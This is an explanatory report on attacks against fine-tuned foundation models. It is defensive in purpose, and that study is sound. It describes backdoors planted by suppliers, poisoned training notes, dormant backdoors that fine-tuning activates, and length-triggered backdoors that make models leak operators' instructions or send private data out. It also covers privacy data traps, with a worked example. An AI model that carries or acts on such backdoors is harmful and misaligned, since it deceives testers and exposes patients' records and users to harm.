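# Adversarial attacks and privacy leaks in models fine-tuned from foundation models

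## What fine-tuning changes, and who can attack the result

A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains on broad data so that other people can adapt it to many tasks. Most specialised AI models begin as one. A hospital or a bank that wants a model for its own documents rarely trains one from scratch, because that takes weeks or months of computing and an enormous collection of text. Instead, it takes an existing model, called the base model, and trains it a little further on a much smaller dataset of its own. This is called fine-tuning, and the result is the fine-tuned (or downstream) model. There are also lighter ways to adapt a foundation model. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists in-context learning, in which the user puts instructions or examples into the prompt and the model's weights (the numbers that determine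 its output) stay the same.

A team that fine-tunes a foundation model did not choose the base model's training data and usually cannot find out exactly how the developer trained it, so the team inherits the base model's weaknesses without seeing them. Fine-tuning can also weaken safe behaviour that the developer trained into the model, and it can leave traces of confidential records that outsiders may be able to recover.

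### From base model to specialised model

*New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's life into pre-training, fine-tuning and inference, when people use the model. For chat models, it helps to treat the developer's safety training before release as a separate stage.

In pre-training the weights start out random. The developer runs huge amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) that actually occurs. In symbols, training lowers the loss

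L(θ) = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ),

where θ stands for all the weights together, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability that the model gives to that token after the ones before it.

A model that has only been pre-trained continues any text plausibly, including harmful text. Developers therefore train it further on example conversations and then, commonly, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer adjusts the chat model towards answers that score well. OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-3 to make InstructGPT, and Yang, Zhu and colleagues credit the method with reducing harmful output. Models learn to refuse harmful requests largely at this stage. Safety training adjusts the same weights that encode grammar and medical vocabulary, so any later training can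 alter its effects.

Fine-tuning repeats the procedure on new data, starting from the released weights θ₀. The result is

θ = θ₀ + Δ,

the base weights plus a change. This simple sum explains much of what can go wrong. Whatever someone planted in θ₀ is still present unless Δ happens to cancel it. Everything the model has picked up from the private dataset is in Δ, and anyone who holds both sets of weights can work out Δ by subtraction. And if the loss measures only how well the model predicts the new documents, it contains no term for refusing harmful requests. Refusals survive only so far as Δ leaves them alone.

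### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

In full fine-tuning, Δ can alter every weight. *Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this method as the most flexible, but also as resource-intensive and prone to overfitting when data are scarce, meaning that the model fits its particular training examples instead of the general pattern. The survey also covers several methods that need fewer resources and leave most or all of the base weights fixed. Some train only the model's bias terms, some add trainable vectors to the input or to each layer, and some insert small modules between existing parts.

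Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the cheap method that matters most here. It keeps the base weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights, the LoRA adapter. A language model consists mostly of large matrices, and one of 4,096 by 4,096 is typical at around 8 billion parameters (another word for weights). Full fine-tuning can change all 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers in it. LoRA writes the new matrix as

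W = W₀ + BA,

where W₀ is the fixed original, A has r rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and r columns. The number r is the rank, which the team chooses. At rank 8 the two thin matrices hold 8 × 4,096 + 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 weights between them, about 0.4% of the original count. At two bytes per weight, that is roughly 131 kilobytes in place of 34 megabytes. (Some versions also multiply BA by a fixed scaling factor, which does not affect the count.)

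For this matrix, A reduces the input x from 4,096 numbers to eight, and B expands those eight back to 4,096. The adapter's contribution can therefore vary in only eight independent directions, whereas full fine-tuning allows thousands. According to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, LoRA costs less and needs less data, while full fine-tuning has higher potential quality.

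The 0.4% figure is not a measure of safety. A model has many such matrices, so its adapter can still have millions of weights, and the percentage does not measure how far those weights shift the model's behaviour or how much text they can store. A team can share the adapter as a separate small file, or add BA into W₀ after training, which leaves a matrix of the original size, so the form of a file does not show which method produced it.

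### The hospital example

The rest of this report uses one example. A hospital downloads a chat model with 8 billion parameters. The model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the weights for anyone to copy. The hospital fine-tunes it on 10,000 discharge notes, the summaries doctors write when patients go home, so that it can draft new notes and answer questions about them in the hospital's style. Staff type requests into a query interface and read the replies, but never handle the weights.

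This is a fairly large dataset for fine-tuning. Du and colleagues put the usual size at a few hundred to several thousand examples, and Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500. The dataset is also awkward because each note links a person to dates, diagnoses and drugs, in combinations that may occur nowhere else in the model's training data, and because the notes come from many sources, perhaps including a transcription contractor or a partner clinic.

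The hospital faces three risks. The model could give an incorrect output, such as the wrong dose, or a harmful one, such as instructions that the base model would have refused to give. It could also reveal private data from the notes.

### Four attackers

Who could cause these outcomes depends on what each person controls or can see. Yang, Zhu and colleagues sort attacks by the stage at which the attacker can intervene and by what the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access knows the weights and training details, while one with black-box access can only send queries and read the results. Du and colleagues add capabilities that matter for fine-tuning in particular, including having the original model for comparison, being able to publish a model that others will build on, and having a copy of the training data with the sensitive parts masked. For terms beyond fine-tuning, *Adversarial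 Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) provides a general taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST. In the hospital's case, these distinctions produce four positions.

**The supplier of the base model** controls every weight in θ₀ before the hospital starts fine-tuning. The supplier may be the original developer or anyone who altered and republished the file before it reached the hospital. A supplier can plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Ordinary test questions do not contain the trigger, so a backdoored model can pass them all. A supplier can also plant a privacy backdoor, which makes models fine-tuned from the base model leak their training data.

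**The contributor of training data** controls some of the 10,000 notes and nothing else. This attacker can use data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Data poisoning is another way to plant a backdoor, and it requires no access to the hospital's computers, only the ability to supply or change documents used for training.

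**The user who can only send queries** might be a curious employee or someone with a stolen password. This attacker can look for adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly to make the model get them wrong, and for requests that get past its refusals. The attacker can also try membership inference, a privacy attack that works out whether a given record was in the training data. In this case, that would reveal that a particular person had been a patient. Another privacy attack, data extraction, gets the model to reproduce text or personal details from its training data.

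Black-box access limits an attacker less when the base model is public. The user can download the base model, use its weights to prepare an attack, and then try that attack on the hospital's model. This is called a transfer attack. The public model helps with privacy attacks too. If the hospital's model gives a sentence a far higher probability than the base model does, the difference is a hint that the sentence, or something close to it, was in the notes. This is why Du and colleagues call the risk from publicly released base models nearly unavoidable. The comparison is harder if the interface returns only text, without probabilities.

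**The holder of the weights** has a copy of the model, which the hospital released or someone stole. This attacker can do everything the query user can, without logging or a limit on attempts. They can also subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights to get Δ, and train the model further to remove its refusals. An adapter file is enough for all of this because the base model is already public.

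| Attacker | Wrong output | Harmful output | Private data | Tests that answer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier of the base model | Backdoor that causes an error when the trigger appears | Backdoor that switches refusals off | Privacy backdoor | Check the base model for planted behaviour and for leak-causing changes before training |
| Contributor of training data | Poisoned notes that teach a false answer | Poisoned notes that weaken refusals | Poisoned notes that make other records easier to recover | Screen the data; compare the model's conduct before and after fine-tuning |
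| User with queries only | Adversarial examples, often prepared on the public base model | Requests that get past refusals | Membership inference and data extraction from replies | Try transfer attacks; run refusal, membership and extraction tests through the interface |
| Holder of the weights | Adversarial examples computed on the model itself | Further training that removes refusals | Membership inference and data extraction with full access | Repeat the tests with full access, and retrain against refusals, before any file leaves the hospital |

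The usual measure for attacks on outputs is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wants. Membership tests need a different score, because a method that labels every record a member would catch all the real members but also mislabel every non-member.

An attack can also combine rows of the table. A supplier who plants a privacy backdoor collects nothing until someone queries the finished model or obtains its weights, so the attack needs two positions and the hospital has two chances to stop it. Du and colleagues consider such combinations relatively simple to carry out.

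Most defences against these attackers rely on testing, which covers only the attacks the tester thought to try. Differential privacy is an exception because it puts a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the outcome of training. A number called epsilon sets the limit, and a smaller epsilon makes it tighter. This limit holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it addresses only private data and gives no assurance about refusals or backdoors.

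### Where fine-tuning happens now

The hospital could have avoided handling weights by using a hosted service, where the customer uploads data and the provider trains and runs the model. That option is narrowing for proprietary models. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models work only as long as their base models do, and OpenAI has set 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. A customer who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 at the last opportunity could therefore use the resulting model on the standard service for little more than a week.

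Other companies still offer hosted fine-tuning, mostly of smaller or older proprietary models. Microsoft kept GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini open to fine-tuning on its Foundry platform, but only for customers who had joined by 31 March 2026. In June 2026 Google opened previews of supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and of reinforcement fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Amazon offers both proprietary and open-weight models. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists fifteen: seven of Amazon's own, one from Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024) and seven open-weight Llama models from Meta, including an 8-billion-parameter chat model of the kind the hospital uses. All the models in AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for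 12 additional models* (2026) are open-weight.

So a model can be both hosted and open-weight, which matters for the table above. With a proprietary base model, outsiders have no public copy to prepare attacks on, but the customer cannot inspect the base weights and must send its training data to the provider. A customer who fine-tunes Llama on Amazon's servers also has to send its data away, and attackers can still use the public copy of Llama.

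Nobody publishes the share of fine-tuning that starts from open weights, since companies rarely disclose the models they adapt in private, but the public part is very large. Hugging Face (2026), the main site for sharing models, counted more than 2 million public models in 2025 and reported that users were increasingly making their own fine-tuned models and adapters. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a study of 1.86 million models on the site, traced large family trees in which one fine-tuned model becomes the parent of the next.

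Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* found that fine-tuning in 2025 was concentrated on five model families: Qwen (from the Chinese company Alibaba), Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Google's open models. The analysis excluded models with five downloads or fewer. According to Constellation Research, Hugging Face's report of August 2026 counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, with roughly 180 to 210 more appearing each day, and 82,506 of Google's models. In a statement to Fortune (2026), Alibaba put the Qwen total at more than 300,000, about twice as high. These counts include compressed copies of models as well as fine-tuned ones.

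A weakness in one popular base model can therefore spread to a very large number of specialised models, sometimes through an intermediary. The third-largest source of derivatives in the August count was Unsloth, a community account that republishes other developers' models in compressed and ready-to-train form. Nothing suggests that Unsloth has tampered with any of them, but a hospital that downloads Qwen from Unsloth has two suppliers to check, Unsloth and Qwen's original developer.

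## Checking the base model and the training data for planted behaviour

Before training, the hospital has a file of base weights and a folder of 10,000 discharge notes. Someone could have planted unwanted behaviour in either, and ordinary quality tests are unlikely to reveal it. Teams have often relied on fine-tuning to remove such behaviour from a base model. Li, Wang and colleagues, who designed an attack called Dormant Backdoor, observe that earlier work mostly treated further training on clean data as a defence. Such training erases many backdoors, but researchers have since shown that an attacker can plan for it.

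### Why fine-tuning can erase a backdoor

A model stores the link between a backdoor's trigger and its response in the same weights as everything else it has learned. Clean discharge notes do not contain the trigger, so the training loss neither directly penalises the backdoor nor protects it. Training on these notes still changes some of the weights the backdoor depends on, and after enough change the trigger no longer produces the response. This erasure is hard to predict because it is a side effect of training.

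*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) cites an older attack on image models that worked 99% of the time when the victim kept part of the network fixed, but never when the victim retrained every layer.

Even training meant to overwrite a backdoor gives mixed results on its own. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in Qwen3-8B, a model the same size as the hospital's, set up as an agent that can send emails, delete files and transfer money. The backdoor made the agent do one of these things when a trigger appeared. They then tested whether a defender who does not know the trigger could overwrite this backdoor by training in a second one, with a trigger the defender chooses. This erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the rest, the original survived wholly or partly, or its trigger began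 to set off the new backdoor's action.

Huang and colleagues then trained the model to ignore the second trigger and do the user's task, which worked much better. Afterwards the original backdoor succeeded less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs. Ordinary task success fell by about four percentage points. When they had planted two to four backdoors together, the overwriting step alone erased only about 36% of them, but the full procedure cleared 19 of 21. Traces of the original trigger remained in the model's intermediate layers even where the bad behaviour had gone. The experiments used one model and one training schedule, and none of the backdoors was designed to withstand further training.

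### Storing a backdoor where fine-tuning barely reaches

An attacker can make a backdoor last by putting it in weights that fine-tuning hardly changes. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, did this with robot-control models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They first fine-tuned a clean model on several tasks and compared the weights before and after. The parts that process images and language had changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements. They then trained a backdoor into the stable parts only, using an everyday object in the scene as the trigger, and fine-tuned the result on clean demonstrations, as a customer would.

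On one of the four groups of tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, the backdoored model completed 95.6% of tasks without the trigger object and 2.0% with it. A clean model completed 96.9% and 96.2%. The attack success rate in this study combines the damage done by the trigger with how normal the model looks without it:

(1 − 2.0/96.2) × (95.6/96.9) ≈ 96.6%.

The new method averaged 95.3% over all four groups. After the same clean fine-tuning, an earlier method, BadVLA, averaged 31.7%, and simple data poisoning averaged 7.8%. On a real robot arm, the new method reached 79.8%, against 36.6% for BadVLA. These scores measure the task success lost when the trigger is present, not how often the robot makes the movement the attacker wanted.

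The 95.3% figure does not apply to the hospital's chat model, which has no separate movement module to absorb most of the change. But a team that leaves much of the base model fixed still keeps whatever someone stored there. Huang and colleagues mention another approach for language models, in which the attacker chooses a backdoor whose weight changes point in the same direction as those of ordinary tasks, so that clean training is less likely to undo it.

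### Backdoors that fine-tuning switches on

An attacker can also plant behaviour that stays dormant until the customer fine-tunes the model, so testing the model as downloaded will not reveal it.

Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) built such models in *Watch your steps*. The attacker wants θ₀ to behave well and θ₀ + Δ to behave badly, but doesn't know which Δ the customer's data will produce. The attacker therefore runs many short practice fine-tunes on general-purpose data, checks how strongly each resulting model shows the unwanted behaviour, and adjusts θ₀ to strengthen that behaviour after fine-tuning. The attacker also trains θ₀ to give answers close to those of a clean model, and randomly perturbs the weights during training so that the effect depends less on any particular fine-tune. The fine-tuned model can show the unwanted behaviour without a trigger in the input.

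The researchers tried this with two unwanted behaviours relevant here: inserting an advertisement into answers and complying with harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which each model showed each behaviour.

| Customer's fine-tuning data | Adverts, attacked Llama 1B | Adverts, attacked Phi-2 | Harmful compliance, attacked Llama 3B | Harmful compliance, clean Llama 3B |
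|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (as downloaded) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| General instructions | 0.1 | 0.6 | 55.5 | 11.0 |
| Computer code | 11.3 | 47.2 | 89.9 | 42.7 |
| Mathematics | 27.5 | 65.3 | 94.7 | 24.2 |
| Medical questions | 48.3 | 43.8 | 92.1 | 22.5 |

Before fine-tuning, the attacked 3B model was slightly safer than the clean one. Fine-tuning on harmless medical questions made it much less safe, taking it to 92.1%. The clean model also became less safe, which is a separate problem, but by much less. The planted behaviour did not always activate; general instructions did not bring out the adverts in either model.

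The attack also lowered the models' test scores, which a careful tester could notice. The attacked 3B model scored 56.4% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 68.5% for the clean one, and the attacked Phi-2 lost almost ten points on a science test. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that the method needs a lot of computing and has been shown only on models of up to 3 billion parameters. It is not known whether it would work on the hospital's 8-billion-parameter model.

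Jin and colleagues built a dormant backdoor into vision encoders, networks that turn an image into numerical features for a classifier. Fine-tuning activates the backdoor, but the attacker still has to add a faint pattern to the image. The researchers chose a pattern that worked across several simulated fine-tunes, trained the encoder on the backdoor together with the real task, and then trained it to suppress the response before release. With aerial photographs, the pattern succeeded 99.5% of the time before the suppression step, 0.01% in the released model, and 87% after the customer's clean fine-tune.

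Another experiment used tissue images from breast cancer patients, with "no tumour" as the attacker's chosen answer. The test images came from a hospital whose images were not in the fine-tuning data. For one common type of network, the usual attack success rate was 91.9%, but that figure includes images that really had no tumour. On a stricter measure, the pattern changed a correct "tumour" to "no tumour" in 71.8% of the tumour images.

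This attacker must guess the customer's task fairly well. When Jin and colleagues planted the backdoor using photographs of house numbers and the customer fine-tuned on handwritten digits, the stricter rate was 0.04%. They also tested Gloaguen and colleagues' method on the aerial photographs, where it did the reverse of what was intended. The backdoor was visible before fine-tuning (97.3%) and faded afterwards (22.4%). Dormancy that works in one setting can therefore fail in another, and a supplier has a harder job if it does not know what the hospital will build.

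### Poisoned notes and false medical facts

People without access to the base model can still plant behaviour through the notes used for fine-tuning. Yang, Jin and colleagues measured the effect of poisoned medical examples in a setting close to the hospital's in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Nature Communications, 2025). They took 1,200 discharge notes from a public database of de-identified intensive-care patients and shortened them with GPT-4. For each note, they generated a normal answer and a harmful one on three tasks: whether to recommend a COVID-19 vaccine, which drugs to prescribe and which tests to order. The harmful answers argued against the vaccine, added a dangerous combination of drugs and ordered unnecessary scans. They fine-tuned on 1,000 notes and tested on the other 200.

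| Model | Training answers | Recommends vaccine | Recommends dangerous drugs | Orders an MRI scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Clean | 99.5% | 0.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | Poisoned | 20.4% | 60.2% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | Clean | 100% | 5.5% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | Poisoned | 12.9% | 94.5% | 98.0% |
| Llama-2 7B | Clean | 95.0% | 1.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2 7B | Poisoned | 1.5% | 91.0% | 90.6% |

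They then varied the share of poisoned examples. The harm grew with the share. For CT scans and X-rays it levelled off once around 75% of the examples were poisoned, but advice against the vaccine kept increasing beyond that point. A contributor who supplies only a handful of the hospital's notes would therefore have little effect in this kind of attack.

Poisoning barely changed the models' scores on general medical benchmarks. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o entirely on poisoned answers, producing one model for each task, and tested each model on three standard sets of medical questions. The model trained on bad vaccine advice scored 78.9% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, against 81.9% for its clean counterpart. The model trained to order needless tests scored slightly higher than its clean counterpart on all three sets. Two of the nine comparisons show drops larger than the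 stated margins of error would easily explain, the biggest being 6.5 points, but a tester with no clean counterpart would have had nothing to compare the scores with. These models had no hidden trigger, so anyone who asked them directly about vaccines could have found the problem, but the benchmarks missed it because their questions covered other topics.

A supplier can plant false medical facts in a model without putting poisoned notes in its training data. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, edited about 1.1% of a model's weights, all in one layer. The layer multiplies an internal representation k of a subject, such as a drug, by a matrix W to retrieve an associated fact, v = Wk. The researchers changed W just enough for the same k to retrieve a false fact. In tests on 1,025 facts, the edited models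 became much more likely to complete a sentence with the false fact, even when the researchers reworded the question, and gave coherent but wrong explanations based on it.

Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, did not change, but a Llama-3 8B model edited with related falsehoods answered 36% of questions from the US medical licensing exam differently from the original model. The same technique also raised the success rate of harmful requests against a Llama-3 chat model from 2% to 58%. Han and colleagues found that the false facts lasted through a conversation, but this does not show whether they would last through fine-tuning.

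### How few examples a backdoor needs

Even a small share of poisoned data can plant a backdoor, although the shares in the vaccine experiment were large. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that a near-constant number of poisoned documents is enough to plant a backdoor in models of different sizes. Larger models normally train on more text, so the necessary share shrinks as models grow. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites experiments in which poison making up between 0.01% and 0.1% of the pre-training data still had an effect after fine-tuning.

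The difference probably comes from whether the training examples contradict each other. In the vaccine experiment, clean and poisoned examples gave opposite answers to the same kind of question, so the model's behaviour depended on which were more common. A trigger removes this conflict because the model can learn the normal answer for ordinary inputs and the attacker's answer for inputs with the trigger, and both fit the training data.

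In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used the length of the input as a trigger, instead of a word or phrase. Language models need information about each token's position to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", and they can learn to respond to length from this information. As few as 90 poisoned examples planted a reliable backdoor. The inputs in these examples were all normal, readable text of the right length, and only the answers were wrong. The researchers got backdoored models to reveal their operators' confidential instructions. In another demonstration, once a conversation passed the chosen length, the model tried to send private content to an outsider, although no user had typed anything unusual. At the hospital, a patient's long history could be enough to set off such a backdoor.

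### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Corruption* (Vir and Bhatnagar, 2025) summarises the original demonstration by Cloud and colleagues (2025). A "teacher" model that has been given a trait generates unrelated material, such as number sequences, and a "student" model trained on that material picks up the trait.

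Vir and Bhatnagar tested this with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They trained one copy to agree with users' false statements, which it did more than 90% of the time, and had it write lists of random numbers. They removed lists containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Then they took a second copy, which had learned to correct users, and trained it on between 100 and 8,000 of the remaining lists. With 250 lists, the second copy agreed with false statements about 94% of the time, and more lists made little difference. With more than 500 lists, its truthfulness and other qualities also declined compared with copies trained on numbers from unmodified GPT-2. The exact threshold may not be reliable, because the model was tiny by current standards and the answers were scored by an automatic measure of text similarity.

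A content filter checks each example for harmful meaning, and here no example has any. The trait is in small statistical regularities spread over many lists. A plausible explanation for the transfer is that teacher and student started from the same weights. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers would then shift its weights towards the teacher's, including some that also affect how it treats users. The experiment did not include a teacher and student from different base models.

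Real discharge notes written by doctors do not carry this risk. It arises if the hospital adds synthetic notes to its dataset, or has another model rewrite the notes to remove names. (Openly bad examples in one narrow task can also make a model misbehave much more widely, an effect known as emergent misalignment.)

### Provenance and file hashes

The hospital first checks where its files came from. It can compute a hash of its download, which is a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes, and compare it with the hash that the original developer publishes. It has to get the published hash directly from the developer, since an attacker who republishes an altered model can publish the altered model's hash next to it.

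A match rules out every change made after the developer's release, including edits like those of Han and colleagues, dormant behaviour added by a middleman and tampering meant to leak the notes. Han and colleagues recommend this check, although they say that such schemes have had little testing in large-scale use. A match does not rule out behaviour planted by the developer, or poisoned web pages that the developer unknowingly collected.

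Legitimate modifications also change a model's hash, so a compressed copy from a community account such as Unsloth never matches the original's, even if the account is honest. The hospital can avoid this problem by downloading the original and compressing it in-house. Adapters need the same care as full models. According to *The 'Sure' Trap*, an attacker can share a malicious LoRA adapter whose backdoor can survive being merged with harmless adapters.

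### Comparison with a clean copy

If the hashes differ and the original is available, the hospital can subtract one set of weights from the other. A change confined to a single layer, as in the false-facts study, would stand out. But ordinary fine-tuning by a middleman changes weights throughout the model, and subtraction alone cannot show which changes are harmful. Yang, Jin and colleagues found that adapters trained on poisoned examples tended to have larger weights than clean ones. They also warn that without a clean baseline, nobody can tell whether a single model's weights are unusually large.

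Comparing test scores is easier and detects different problems. The models that Gloaguen and colleagues attacked looked harmless, but many of their benchmark scores were several points below those of clean copies. A drop like that is a reason to reject a file presented as an unmodified copy. It is weaker evidence against an openly modified model, because ordinary compression can also lower scores.

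*You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* describes a 2026 method for building a substitute when no clean copy of the suspect model exists. The tester trains another, clean model to reproduce the suspect's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while reading, on a large set of harmless prompts. The substitute should then match the suspect on other harmless prompts but not where hidden behaviour is involved, so large mismatches narrow the tester's search. The developers of the method accept that it also flags many prompts that do not activate the backdoor, but they argue that most of these are close to the real trigger.

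The quality of the clean model also matters in repair. Jin and colleagues tested a method that retrains a backdoored encoder to imitate a reference encoder, and it cut the attack success rate of an already fine-tuned model to below 3%. After another round of ordinary fine-tuning, the rate rose to about 7% when the reference was truly clean and to 25% when it was only a trimmed copy of the suspect encoder.

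### Searching for triggers

In trigger search, the tester tries to work out a backdoor's trigger from the model. For image classifiers, this means looking for a small pattern that pushes many images into the same class. Jin and colleagues ran two established trigger-search detectors on ten models carrying their hidden backdoor. One flagged a single model and named the wrong target class, and the other flagged none, so a negative result from a general detector is weak evidence that a model is clean. A newer detector, CLIP-Inspector, works only on CLIP, one family of vision encoders. It caught all five models it examined, and its repair cut the attack's success rate to about 2% while keeping accuracy at 95%.

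Text is harder to search for triggers because there are so many possible phrases, but a backdoor's side effects on other tasks can help reveal it. In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in a base model for one text-classification task, then reused the model for a different one, keeping the base weights fixed and training only a new output layer. In a task with 14 categories, the model classified 99.88% of texts as "animal" when the trigger word was inserted, compared with about 6% without it. A hospital could look for this effect by inserting many common names and words into its test notes and checking for sudden shifts in the answers. The researchers also showed that an attacker can reduce these side effects without knowing the customer's task, so a model that shows none may still have a backdoor.

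Another option is to reword test questions and see whether the answers change. Rewording lowered the success rate of Yang, Jin and colleagues' poisoned GPT-4o models by about 43 percentage points on average, and of their poisoned Llama-3.3 models by 17. When the researchers also included reworded questions in the poisoned training set, the drop shrank to about 10 points for GPT-4o and disappeared for Llama.

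None of this tests for a trigger based on length. A tester would have to run the same questions at many lengths, from a single line to a very long patient history. That should expose a backdoor that activates above some length, but it could easily miss one that needs an exact length, or one that needs both a certain length and a certain phrase, which Wen and colleagues also built.

### Testing again after a trial fine-tune

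To check for dormant behaviour, the hospital fine-tunes a copy of the base model as a trial, then repeats all the tests on the result. In the advertising experiments, a trial on medical questions would have exposed the behaviour in almost half the answers, while a trial on general instructions would have found almost nothing. The best trial data are therefore notes like the ones the hospital will use, and the training method should match too. Jin and colleagues' backdoor still activated in a single run with LoRA, at a rate of about 55%, so a lighter method does not guarantee safety.

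The hospital also needs a comparison, because clean models also comply with more harmful requests after fine-tuning. If it can, it should fine-tune a trusted model of similar size in the same way. An increase in compliance from 4% to 22% would be in line with the clean Llama 3B's result on medical questions, but an increase to 92% would be far above it.

Backdoors that need a trigger can pass this test too, because fine-tuning activates them but the test questions still lack the trigger. The trial therefore has to include the trigger searches as well as the standard tests. One round of fine-tuning may also be too few if the hospital plans yearly updates. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) uses a design that a tester could copy. It trains the model on clean data for the backdoor's own task, then on unrelated tasks (programming and mathematics).

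Quantising a model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory, can also activate hidden behaviour. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes work by Egashira and colleagues in which a model behaves normally at full precision but turns malicious when the user quantises it. If the hospital intends to run a quantised model, it has to test the quantised version.

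### Sampling the training data

The obvious way to check the notes is to read some of them. If 90 of the 10,000 are poisoned, which was enough for the length-based backdoor, the chance that a random sample of n notes includes at least one is about 1 − 0.991ⁿ. That is 60% for 100 notes and 99% for 500. A clinician who spent a few days reading the notes would almost certainly read a poisoned one.

A reader who comes across a poisoned example must still recognise it. A clinician would probably notice a note that recommends a dangerous drug combination, or a long, normal question with an absurd answer. Automatic reviewers are not a safe replacement for clinicians. When Yang, Jin and colleagues asked GPT-4 to distinguish harmful answers from clean ones, its accuracy was below 1%, perhaps partly because the harmful answers came with convincing medical reasons. Some poisoned examples would get past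 clinicians too. *The 'Sure' Trap* describes training examples whose answers contain only a word of agreement, and no single example looks dangerous.

Counting can find patterns that readers miss. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, proposed using word frequencies to identify trigger words in a fine-tuning dataset. A word that appears mostly alongside one answer, with no medical reason, deserves a closer look. The hospital could count note lengths in the same way, and run each count separately for every contractor and partner clinic, since a poisoner normally controls only one source.

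Reading and counting both fail to detect subliminal traits. The hospital therefore has to know which model produced any synthetic or machine-rewritten notes and test that model as carefully as its own base model. If the supplier of the notes cannot name the model, it is safer to leave them out.

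## Checking the base model and the training data for traps that leak private data

The hospital trains on its own computers and sends nothing back to the supplier of the base model. The supplier can still obtain some of the discharge notes, because training stores information about them in weights the supplier prepared. In a privacy backdoor, the supplier sets these weights so that the information is easier to recover later, either from the finished model's weights or from its replies. The model can still give good answers, so staff might use it for years without noticing the backdoor.

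Researchers have demonstrated several privacy backdoors since 2024. A September 2026 study shows that someone who contributes training data can extract other contributors' data without modifying the base model.

### A unit that stores one training example

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, built what they call data traps. The idea is easiest to see in a single unit of a neural network. The unit multiplies each number in its input x by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b (the bias), and outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

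h = max(0, w·x + b).

When the total is negative, small changes to w and b don't affect the model's answer, so training changes them only when the total is positive. Let g be the rate at which the loss rises as h rises, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. One step then changes the weights by −ηg·x and the bias by −ηg, so dividing the change in the weights by the change in the bias gives the input x.

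Suppose the model represents each discharge note as two numbers between 0 and 1, and the supplier has set w = (1, 1) and b = −1.5. Most notes leave the unit inactive, such as one represented as (0.3, 0.6), which gives 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.6. Then a training note represented as (0.9, 0.8) gives 1.7 − 1.5 = 0.2, which activates the unit. If ηg is 2, the unit changes as follows.

| | First weight | Second weight | Bias |
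|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Change | −1.8 | −1.6 | −2 |
| After | −0.8 | −0.6 | −3.5 |

The supplier knows the starting values, so once it has the finished weights, it can subtract to get the changes. It then divides −1.8 and −1.6 by −2 to recover 0.9 and 0.8, the numbers that represent the note.

The record also has to last through thousands of later training steps. Both weights and the bias are now negative, so no input made of numbers between 0 and 1 can produce a positive total. The unit stays inactive for the rest of training, so its weights keep the record.

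This only works if g is positive. If ηg had been −2, the weights would have risen to 2.8 and 2.6 and the bias to 0.5. Every later note would then have activated the unit, and the resulting changes would have obscured the first note's change. Feng and Tramèr worked with classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes, and made a positive g likely by strongly amplifying the unit's output before the final layer. An input that activates the unit then pushes the classifier towards an essentially arbitrary class. With 100 classes, that class is wrong about 99 times in 100, and training corrects the mistake by pushing the unit's output down. With two classes, the trap would fail about half the time.

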